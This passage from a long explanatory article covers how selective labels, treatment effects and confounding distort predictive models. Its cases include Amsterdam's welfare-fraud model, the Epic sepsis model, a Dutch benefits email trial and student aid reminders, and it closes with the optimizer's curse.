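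Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit in each of two districts, one northern and one southern, and 5% of the claims in each are fraudulent. Inspectors check 20% of the northern claims and 5% of the southern ones, picked at random. An inspection costs 1 and always detects fraud, and each fraud detected is worth 200. The expected gain from inspecting a claim is therefore 200 × its probability of fraud − 1. An analyst who counts every uninspected claim as honest gets these figures.

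| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Inspected claims | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 1% | 0.25% |
| Estimated gain per inspection | 1 | −0.5 |
| True gain per inspection | 9 | 9 |

Based on the estimates, the office would inspect only in the north. Each inspection there gains 9 when the office expected 1, so the results beat the forecast and nobody has a reason to doubt the model. But the office gives up the 90,000 it could have gained by inspecting all 10,000 southern claims, and adding the new inspections to the training record would make it even more lopsided.

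The northern records are also compatible with any fraud rate from 1% to 81%, because the 8,000 uninspected claims could all be honest, all be fraudulent, or be a mix. By counting them all as honest, the analyst has picked the lowest of these rates.

Leaving out the uninspected claims gives the correct fraud rate of 5% in both regions (100/2,000 in the north and 25/500 in the south), but only because the inspectors picked claims at random. Suppose instead that northern inspectors check exactly those claimants who give evasive answers at the counter, and that nobody records who was evasive. Of the 10,000 claimants, 1,000 are evasive and 470 of those commit fraud, while only 30 of the other 9,000 do. The fraud rate among inspected claims is then 47%, so a model trained on them estimates a gain of 0.47 × 200 − 1 = 93 for anyone with the same recorded features. Among the 9,000 people whom nobody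 inspected, the real fraud rate is 1 in 300, and an inspection loses 0.33 on average.

Judges and inspectors often have information that the records lack. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that a judge's decision to release a defendant and a customer's decision to accept a loan both probably depend on such information. It adds that several existing methods for selective labels assume that decisions don't depend on it. More records of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same sort of people. A model that estimates its own confidence doesn't help either, because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, nobody can measure its accuracy on cases whose outcomes weren't observed.

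The most direct check is to inspect some claims at random. Inspecting 400 of the uninspected southern claims would cost the office 400 and should uncover about 20 frauds, worth 4,000. The estimated southern fraud rate would then be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the figure of −0.5 was wrong.

Where random checks are impossible, differences between decision-makers can partly replace them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would reoffend. Some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases to them almost at random, so lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants on average. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers used this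 setup in a method called contraction.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. The log contains outcomes for all 70 who remain. If 7 of them reoffend, compared with 10 of the 70 released by the strict judge, selecting by score did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data*, algorithms outperformed some judges on this test. But the lenient judge still chose the 10 defendants who stayed in jail, so the result depends on her decisions as well as the algorithm's. A benefits office could run the same test, starting with the claims selected by the caseworker who sends the most for inspection.

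Other methods fill in missing outcomes using assumptions. *Learning under selective labels* proposes doing this for cases on which human experts consistently agree. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the analyst fills in the bad outcome they all expected. The model can then learn from these cases instead of extrapolating to them, but any prejudice the experts share also enters the data as if it were fact.

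### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began to design Smart Check, a fraud model trained on past investigations and meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. The city let journalists examine the model. Caseworkers pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports, based on figures from a city adviser, that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

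The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. So the model was trained on people whom caseworkers already suspected, but it had to score everyone. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

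Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of all applications deserve investigation, and that deserving applications otherwise look alike in both groups, as do undeserving ones. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among all applications, the odds shrink by a factor of 7/93 to about 0.096, a probability of 9%. A threshold that seems to select applications that are more likely than not to deserve investigation would then admit many that probably don't.

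The first tests, in 2022, also showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city ran it on applications from the preceding year, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than people with it, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were wrongly flagged more often than women. The city had also taken the unusual step of examining its caseworkers, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

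In these comparisons, which group fares worse depends on the measure. The city looked at wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, that share was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones. But among flagged applicants, 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. The same figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". With rates that high, the cases can't be typical of all applications, so we can't use them to judge whether the two groups really differ.

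To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applicants worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the rest. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Reweighting past investigations can't supply outcomes for people whom nobody investigated.

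In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Both groups had also fared worse with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found the drop in performance hard to explain but thought the threshold was too low, which fits the calculation above. A low threshold would explain the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed.

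Chance may have played a part. In a hypothetical example where the model wrongly flags 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, women are 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a difference at least that large would appear nearly one time in five. A sample of 1,600 applications can therefore reveal little about bias in smaller groups.

The pilot also recreated the gap in the original data. According to the city's description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged. The others went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them for investigation, but an error in an application that nobody referred could go unnoticed. Re-examining a random sample of the unflagged applications, again without consequences for the applicants, would have shown how many errors the model missed.

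In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its manager had wanted another year or so of testing. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased, and one of the data scientists objected that this was "a bit like no decision". But the pilot had shown new bias and no gain in accuracy. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had also opposed the project from the start. It considered the project disproportionate because, by its count, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model's register entry, last changed in September 2025, gives its status as "out of use" but still lists greater accuracy and more equal treatment as advantages.

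### Treatment that hides the risk

Inspectors can leave an outcome unrecorded, but a treatment changes the outcome itself. Suppose that patients with a certain condition die at a rate of 20% without intensive treatment and 5% with it. Doctors know this and treat 90% of them. The death rate in the log is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If 10% of ordinary patients die, a model trained on this log ranks the patients with the dangerous condition as safer than the rest. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would send these patients home first. Of 1,000 such patients, 65 died under the old practice, and 200 would die if none received the treatment.

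Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the fault, because doctors treated those patients in the same way. The model's prediction of 6.5% would be correct as long as the hospital did not change treatment in response to it.

The best-known case is from 1990s research on which pneumonia patients needed to be admitted to hospital. One model learned from the records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The project's most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the asthma rule and similar rules that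 nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that people can read, from the same family as Amsterdam's, and found the asthma pattern again. A doctor can delete the rule by hand, but only someone who knows hospital practice would see that it is wrong. Even then, in the example above, deleting it would raise the patients' predicted risk only to the ordinary 10%, when their risk without treatment is 20%.

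The same thing can happen in the loan process. Suppose a group of customers leaves with a probability of 0.6 if nobody calls and 0.3 if someone does, and staff called 80% of them in the past. The risk in the log is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a risk threshold of 0.5, Shoush and Dumas's method would not select this group. Yet a call lowers the risk by 0.30 and, at a cost of 1, gains 0.30 × 20 − 1 = 5 per customer.

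An organisation can look for masked risk by tabulating how often staff treated each kind of case. Where nearly everyone was treated, the recorded risk may be low only because the treatment worked. The organisation can then estimate the risk from untreated cases alone, if there are enough of them. But if staff had unrecorded reasons for leaving those cases untreated, confounding will distort this estimate too.

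### Scores that learn from the staff's reaction

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and often starts antibiotics before the diagnosis is certain. These orders enter the patient's record, where a model can use them as signs of sepsis. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 60 of the other patients. A model that gives a high score to patients with a culture order and a low score to everyone else detects 80% of the sepsis cases. Its ranking accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Before the doctors place their orders, the model gives every patient the same score and does no better than guessing.

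Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this problem in the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 20 minutes. The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They noted when each patient met the formal definition of sepsis, and when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. The researchers recalculated the model's accuracy using three different cut-off times.

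| Scores counted | Ranking accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians' first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's copying of clinicians explains only part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.47. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when less is known about the patient. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its accuracy fell from 0.60 before the definition was met to 0.51 before the first order, a loss of 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same step. If the two models are comparable, more than half of Epic's loss at that step may come from the harder task. Either way, Epic's model gave no useful warning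 when doctors would have needed one.

Epic's spokesperson responded that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and reported better patient outcomes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). One such study compared a hospital before and after it introduced the alerts and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterwards. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that study highly prone to bias. It identified sepsis by billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

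Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals train or fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model's ranking accuracy was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the clinicians' first order were counted, so it no longer depends mainly on clinicians' suspicions. False alarms remain common, as only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

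This test is partly circular, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it. The alerts were also live during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. This effect is probably small, because the researchers found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

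Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, hiding its scores from clinicians to avoid the effect of live alerts. The model's accuracy was 0.89 by the definition on which they had trained it, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. But accuracy fell substantially, to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, and they leave this out of their conclusion. Another measure, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients counted, improved at the same cut-off. The mix of patients may therefore have changed too, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the model's reliance on doctors.

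A sepsis warning may come too late to help even if it comes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition that many models use as their target. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the revised model in Massachusetts gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before patients met the definition. The patients were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest judging a warning by how early it comes relative to when a doctor would act.

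A bank can apply the same test to its risk model. If employees phone the applicants they expect to lose, many failures in the log will come shortly after a call, and the model will learn to associate calls with failure. The bank should find the earliest sign of an employee's concern in each application, discard all later scores, and measure accuracy again. If the model ranks applications well only after the call, it adds little to what the employee already knew.

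## Deciding whom to treat: predicted risk or predicted effect

Suppose the bank has chosen the right outcome and recorded it reliably, but its staff have time for only one more second offer today. One applicant has a risk of 0.90 because she is about to sign with another lender, and a second offer would lower it by only 0.02. Another has a risk of 0.55 because he is waiting for a better rate, and a second offer would lower it by 0.15. A list sorted by risk puts her first, even though, at the usual costs, the offer to her has a gain of 0.02 × 20 − 1 = −0.6 and the offer to him has a gain of 0.15 × 20 − 1 = 2.

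A high risk score means that a case will probably end badly, but not that the intervention would address the cause. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring for Cost-Aware Cycle Time Reduction* (Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues, 2021) describes a loan application that is running late because the employee handling it is busy. Phoning the applicant for missing documents would take up more of the employee's time and hardly speed up the application.

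If the bank knew everyone's true effect, ranking by effect would be best. If it treated someone with an effect of 0.02 and left out someone with an effect of 0.15, swapping the two would save another 0.13 × 20 = 2.6. With no limit on the number of offers, it would treat everyone above the break-even effect, a rule that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) states in general form. But the bank has only scores, and its risk scores may be fairly accurate while its effect scores are poor, so it needs evidence to tell which ranking works better in practice.

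### What happened when organisations acted on risk

The UWV is the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Its roughly 300,000 recipients must report any other earnings each month. The form asks for "social security wages", which are neither gross pay nor take-home pay, and many people get the figure wrong. The agency then pays them too much and has to claim the money back. This happens to about 12,000 people a month, usually for a few hundred euros each, according to *Accurate Predictions, Invalid Recommendations* (Dees, de Leoni and colleagues, 2021).

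In *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019), Dees, de Leoni and colleagues trained a risk model on the records of 73,153 former recipients. They tested it on 86,850 other cases at the agency's Amsterdam branch between August and October 2017. In the experimental group of 35,812 cases, they sent the 6,747 with a risk score above 0.8 an email that explained the most common mistakes and linked to further help on the agency's website. Overpayment claims followed in 3.8% of the experimental group and 4.0% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

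The model did find risky cases. The tenth with the highest scores accounted for 19% of all claims, about twice the share expected from a random tenth. Dees and colleagues therefore blame the email. Of the 6,747 recipients, 4,065 opened it and only 294 clicked on a link. In brainstorming sessions, staff had also considered checking the forms themselves or getting pay data from employers sooner, but they chose email because it was cheap. One of the people involved later said that customers make almost no mistakes once an employee has talked them through the form. If so, that is a reason to phone customers rather than email them. The researchers acknowledge that they could have checked past records to see whether information and support were associated with fewer claims.

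The trial measured the email's effect imprecisely, though, because only 19% of the experimental group received it. Even a useful email would barely have changed the group's average. If the whole difference of 0.2 percentage points came from the emailed cases, the email lowered their rate by about 1 point. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a slight rise in their rate to a fall of more than 2 points. Comparing the emailed cases with control cases that also scored above 0.8 would have been much more informative.

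Of the people who clicked on a link, 10.9% had a claim, compared with 6.2% of those who opened the email without clicking. About three quarters of those who clicked had other income to report and half had faced an earlier claim, so they were already more likely to make a mistake. The difference therefore doesn't show that the website confused them.

The 6.2% is far below the scores of more than 0.8 that the model gave these people, and the email can't have caused the gap. At the control group's rate, the whole experimental group would have had about 1,430 claims, whereas 80% of 6,747 is about 5,400. Such scores can rank people but are useless as probabilities. With costs of 20 and 1 and an assumed effectiveness of 0.5, the alarm formula gives an email a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 7 at a risk of 80%, but −0.38 at a risk of 6.2%.

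People at high risk can sometimes still be helped. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial with a large telecommunications company, in which the researchers took customers who were likely to leave and put a random subset of them on a list for a phone call. This reduced the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The trial doesn't show that calls work better on these customers than on others. With an effect of this size, a call is also worth the money only if losing a customer costs more than about 53 times as much as the call.

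### Testing the two rankings against each other

A fair comparison of targeting by risk and targeting by effect needs randomly assigned interventions at every level of risk. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza compared the two approaches for customer retention campaigns in *Retention Futility* (2018). According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the campaign reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by risk.

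*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a model that instead ranks customers by the campaign's effect on profit, after subtracting its cost. In two field experiments, this approach was significantly more profitable than competing models. Ranking by profit also narrows the gap between what the model optimises and the true objective.

The most detailed comparison concerns student aid. American students must reapply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline for early applications. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 reminded randomly chosen community-college students by text and email. In 2017, half of 25,167 students got the reminders, which raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, estimated how much of this gain the university would have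 kept if it had reminded only half of the students. They tested each way of choosing that half on students whose records they hadn't used to build it. The last column of the table is calculated from their estimates.

| Students who get a reminder | Share of the full gain | Extra on-time applications per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the highest risk of missing the deadline | Under a third | 20 |
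| Random half | 50% | 34 |
| Half with the highest effect scores | 68% | 47 |
| Half with the highest effects in a simple model based on risk | About 75% | 51 |
| Everyone | 100% | 69 |

Reminding the students who seemed least likely to apply worked worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is also unlikely to change these students' minds. Some had dropped out of college, and reminders did less for them. Reminders worked best on students who were already close to applying. When the university could remind a large share of the students, even starting with those most likely to apply worked better than starting with those for whom a reminder had the largest predicted effect.

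The reminders were cheap and showed no sign of doing harm, so the university could have sent them to everyone. The researchers note that targeting would mainly have spared some students many messages. The experiment was also designed to measure an average effect, not differences between students. The 95% ranges for the effect scores (60% to 77%) and the simple model (67% to 84%) overlap, so their order is less certain than the failure of risk targeting.

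On the loan log, Shoush and Dumas report a much larger advantage for ranking by effect. Ranking by gain gave a total of 10,000 from treating 25% of the cases, while ranking by risk gave 1,400 from treating 50%. But they calculated both totals as if the effect scores were accurate, which favours the ranking that uses those scores. The totals may also be in different units, because they write that for the risk ranking they count the effect itself as the gain. If they added up effects without multiplying them by 20, then 1,400 is a number of lost customers avoided, worth 28,000 before the cost of the offers, and the totals can't be compared.

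### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Schools in Wisconsin use an early warning system that predicts which students will drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the system with nearly a decade of data. The researchers question whether schools need individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that, because Wisconsin is highly segregated, data about whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as individual scores do, and he considered this approach "much more actionable". If 30% of the students at one school drop out and 5% at another, a state deciding where to pay for smaller classes doesn't need to rank the students within each school.

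In the version of the paper published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues add that their argument holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective interventions exist. The argument applies to places where inequality largely determines the outcome. Individual scores could still be useful where students at the same school differ greatly.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the Wisconsin system came without guidance on how to act on its risk scores, and there is no record of what schools did. Without a record of the interventions, nobody can learn effect scores from the system's logs, however accurate the risk scores are.

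Evidence from other school systems is more encouraging. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experiments by Faria and colleagues (2017) in which early warning systems helped reduce chronic absence and course failures. Because such experiments test the scores together with whatever help the schools gave, they show that the combination can work, but not that ranking students by risk picked those who would benefit most.

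### How models learn effect scores

In the simplest method, the bank trains one model to predict acceptance from a customer's features and a column that records whether staff made a second offer. To estimate the offer's effect on a new applicant, the bank runs the model with the column set to "offer" and again with "no offer", then subtracts the second prediction from the first. This works only if the model has learned how the offer's effect differs between customers. Because the model is trained to predict acceptance, it may give the offer nearly the same effect for everyone, or ignore it, if income and days of silence are much better predictors.

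The model that did best in the student study is a deliberately restricted version of this method. Athey and colleagues first predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder. They then assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. The odds are the probability of applying divided by the probability of not applying. If that number is 1.5, a reminder changes the probabilities as follows.

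| Chance of applying without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |

In this model, reminders have the largest effect on students with a middling probability of applying, because a small push can change their decision. After predicting the baseline probability, the researchers had only three numbers left to estimate, so random patterns in the data could do little to distort the result. But the model would have put the middle group first even if reminders worked differently, for instance best on students with almost no chance of applying.

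The bank can also train separate models on the customers who received a second offer and on those who did not, predict an applicant's risk with each, and take the difference. This method does not restrict how the effect varies, but the errors of the two models can add up. If the model without the offer is 0.03 too high and the model with it is 0.03 too low, the effect score is 0.06 too high. This error alone exceeds the break-even effect of 0.05. The problem is worst when staff made few second offers, because the model with the offer then has little training data.

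Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues and Shoush and Dumas use orthogonal random forests, which work in two stages. In the first stage, one model predicts the outcome from the features of the case, and another predicts whether staff intervened. The method subtracts both predictions from what happened and keeps the remainders. In the second stage, it looks for the effect that best fits the equation

unexpected part of the outcome = effect × unexpected part of the treatment

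In the invented log of keen and lukewarm applicants, keenness created a false effect of 24 percentage points. Staff made a second offer to 80% of the keen applicants, and 80% of keen applicants accepted whether or not they had one. For a keen applicant with a second offer, the unexpected part of the treatment is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and for one without it is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The unexpected part of the outcome averages zero for keen applicants both with and without a second offer, because both groups accept at the expected rate of 80%. The same is true of lukewarm applicants, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

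The forest lets the effect differ between customers. Each of its many decision trees sorts past cases into small groups with similar effects. To score a new applicant, the method repeats the calculation, giving more weight to past cases that often land in the same group as the applicant. The causal forest that produced the effect scores in the student study weights cases the same way, using 3,000 trees.

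Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues list four conditions for learning effects from a log, which also apply to the simpler methods. The log must record every important confounder, and there must be overlap between treated and untreated cases. The treatment must also mean the same thing in every case. If "second offer" covers both a phone call with a lower rate and a form letter, the model estimates the effect of a mixture that the bank may never use again. The fourth condition is that treating one case must not change the outcome of another.

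This last condition often fails in a business, because an employee who phones one applicant has less time for the rest. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues admit this but follow the common practice of treating the influence as negligible. This is hardest to defend when staff time is scarce, which is also when the bank most needs a ranking. The researchers also have to assume that the log records every confounder, and say that a randomised experiment is the best remedy.

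### Why effect scores are noisier

Effect scores are less precise than risk scores even if all four conditions hold. Suppose the bank has records of 100 similar customers, about half of whom left. If none received a second offer, the bank's estimate of their risk has a typical error of 0.05. If 50 received one and 50 did not, the bank has to estimate the effect by comparing the two smaller groups, and the typical error is 0.10.

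Effects are also smaller than risks. Risk scores may run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but many decisions about offers depend on whether an effect is nearer 0.05 or 0.10. To tell these apart with reasonable confidence, the bank needs an estimate with a typical error of about 0.025. This requires about 1,600 customers of the same kind if half received an offer, and about 4,400 if a tenth did.

The problem appeared in the student experiment, where Athey and colleagues compared the differences predicted by their causal forest with the measured ones. Across the two years and several versions of the analysis, the measured differences were only about 55% to 79% as large as predicted. In one version, the quarter of students with the highest effect scores responded slightly less than the quarter below them, although chance could explain that reversal. Choosing students by effect score still comfortably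 beat choosing them at random.

### The case for risk scores

When estimated effects are noisy, choosing people based on accurate predictions of their outcomes can therefore work better than choosing them based on the estimated effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), cited by Athey and colleagues, show this in theory and with data.

Suppose two kinds of applicant have true effects of 0.10 and 0.04, and the bank has 100 past cases of each, half of them with an offer. If each effect score has a typical error of 0.10, the scores put the two kinds in the right order only about 66% of the time. If risk scores order such pairs correctly 80% of the time, the bank should use risk. More records reduce the noise in effect scores but don't make risk a better guide to effect, so the two methods are equally good with about 400 cases of each kind, and with 1,600 the effect scores are right more than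 95% of the time.

*The Amenability Framework* (2025) examines when a score can rank people by effect without estimating the effect. The score must be a good signal of amenability, roughly how responsive a person is to the intervention. In advertising and customer retention, amenability depends closely on how much a person already likes the product, which a model can predict from past behaviour. In the paper's advertising data, predictive models ranked people by effect better than direct estimates of the effect did. The paper concludes that experiments may sometimes add little.

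For the same reason, a confounded effect score can still be useful for ranking. If confounding adds 0.20 to everyone's score, the order is still right, and a bank that has staff for exactly 100 offers will make them to the right 100 people. But the bank can't use these scores to decide whether to make the offers at all, because even a customer on whom the offer has no effect would score 0.20, well above the break-even effect of 0.05. Risk scores have the same limitation. The UWV could not determine from a reasonable ranking whether the email was worth sending.

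The bank also has to know which end of the risk ranking to start from. Athey and colleagues note that before the student experiment, it may have seemed plausible to remind either the students least likely to apply or those most likely to. One could argue that the first group had the most to gain, or that the second needed only a push. Only the experiment showed which policy did well and which did worse than chance. The argument for risk scores is therefore strongest where earlier experiments on a similar intervention have already shown which end to start from.

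### Programmes that aim at need

So far, the best policy has meant the one that prevents the most bad outcomes in total. Some programmes instead give priority to the people who are worst off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses transplant priority as an example. If an intervention removes most of the risk for everyone who gets it, the people in greatest danger also benefit most, so both objectives lead to treating nearly the same people.

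In the student study they conflict, because the students with the poorest prospects responded least. Athey and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the outcomes of such students. Suppose a reminder raises one student's chance of applying by 0.03 and another's by 0.09. A university that can remind only one should choose the first if it values her application more than three times as highly as the other student's. If the university states the weight it uses, people can question that judgement, which a ranking by risk would hide.

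Even a programme that prioritises students by need requires estimates of the intervention's effect. If text messages do nothing for the students who are furthest behind, giving those students priority doesn't help them. The researchers also suggest using effect estimates to find the groups for whom the current intervention fails, and then designing a better one. An hour with an adviser might do more for those students, though it would cost more than a text.

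### Choosing between them, and the pilot that would tell

Risk scores are usually good enough if an intervention is cheap, harmless and known to work, and there is good reason to think it helps high-risk cases most. They are also a sensible start when the log contains too few interventions to learn from. The bank needs to know the effects of its offers if they are expensive or can backfire, if many high-risk customers have already made up their minds, or if it must decide how many offers to make as well as to whom.

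A bank that doesn't know which situation it is in can run a pilot at every level of risk. For example, it could take 2,000 applicants from each of three risk bands and make a second offer to a random half of each group.

| Risk band | Lost without an offer | Lost with an offer | Effect | 95% range for the effect | Gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | −0.4 |
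| Middle | 55% | 43% | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 1.4 |
| High | 90% | 89% | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.8 |

Offers clearly make money in the middle band and lose money in the high band. The result for the low band is unclear, because its range includes the break-even effect of 0.05. If the bank had tested offers only on its riskiest customers, it would have seen only the last row and might have given up second offers altogether.

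The pilot can also show whether an effect model is useful. Within each band, the bank can split the applicants into those with higher and lower effect scores, using a model trained on other customers, and measure the effect of the offer in each half. If the offer has a larger effect in the higher-scoring half, the effect scores add information that predicted risk doesn't provide. If the effect is about the same in both halves, the bank can make its offers to the middle band and do without the effect model until it has more data.

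## Why optimising the estimated gain favours errors

When a bank makes offers to the applicants with the highest scores, or adopts the policy with the highest estimated gain, the estimate for whatever it chooses is too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand. This effect, known as the winner's curse or optimizer's curse, is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

### How unbiased estimates become biased

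*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) starts with three options that are each worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, although the option is worth 0. Each estimate is as likely to be below 0 as above it, but the highest of the three is below 0 only if all three are, which happens one time in eight.

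The bias grows with the number of options, but slowly, because very large errors are rare. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the bias never favours the analyst. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option that is truly worth most "best". The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the best one, and at most as high a true value, so

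estimate of chosen − value of chosen ≥ estimate of best − value of best

The right-hand side averages zero because the best option doesn't depend on the estimates and its own estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normal or independent.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ a lot, since the analyst then usually picks the best one. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the analyst picks the best 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. Differences between options therefore reduce the disappointment less than the paper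 had suggested.

An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish disappointment, which is how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate, from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose a bank's offer A is truly worth 3 per customer and offer B is worth 2, but a trial estimates A at 2.5 and B at 4. The bank picks B, expects 4 and gets 2, so its disappointment is 2. It could have had 3, so its regret is 1. When three options are all worth 0, regret is always zero, but disappointment is greatest. In the paper's simulations, picking the option with the highest uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest whenever the options differed, but that estimate was often a poor forecast of the option's true value.

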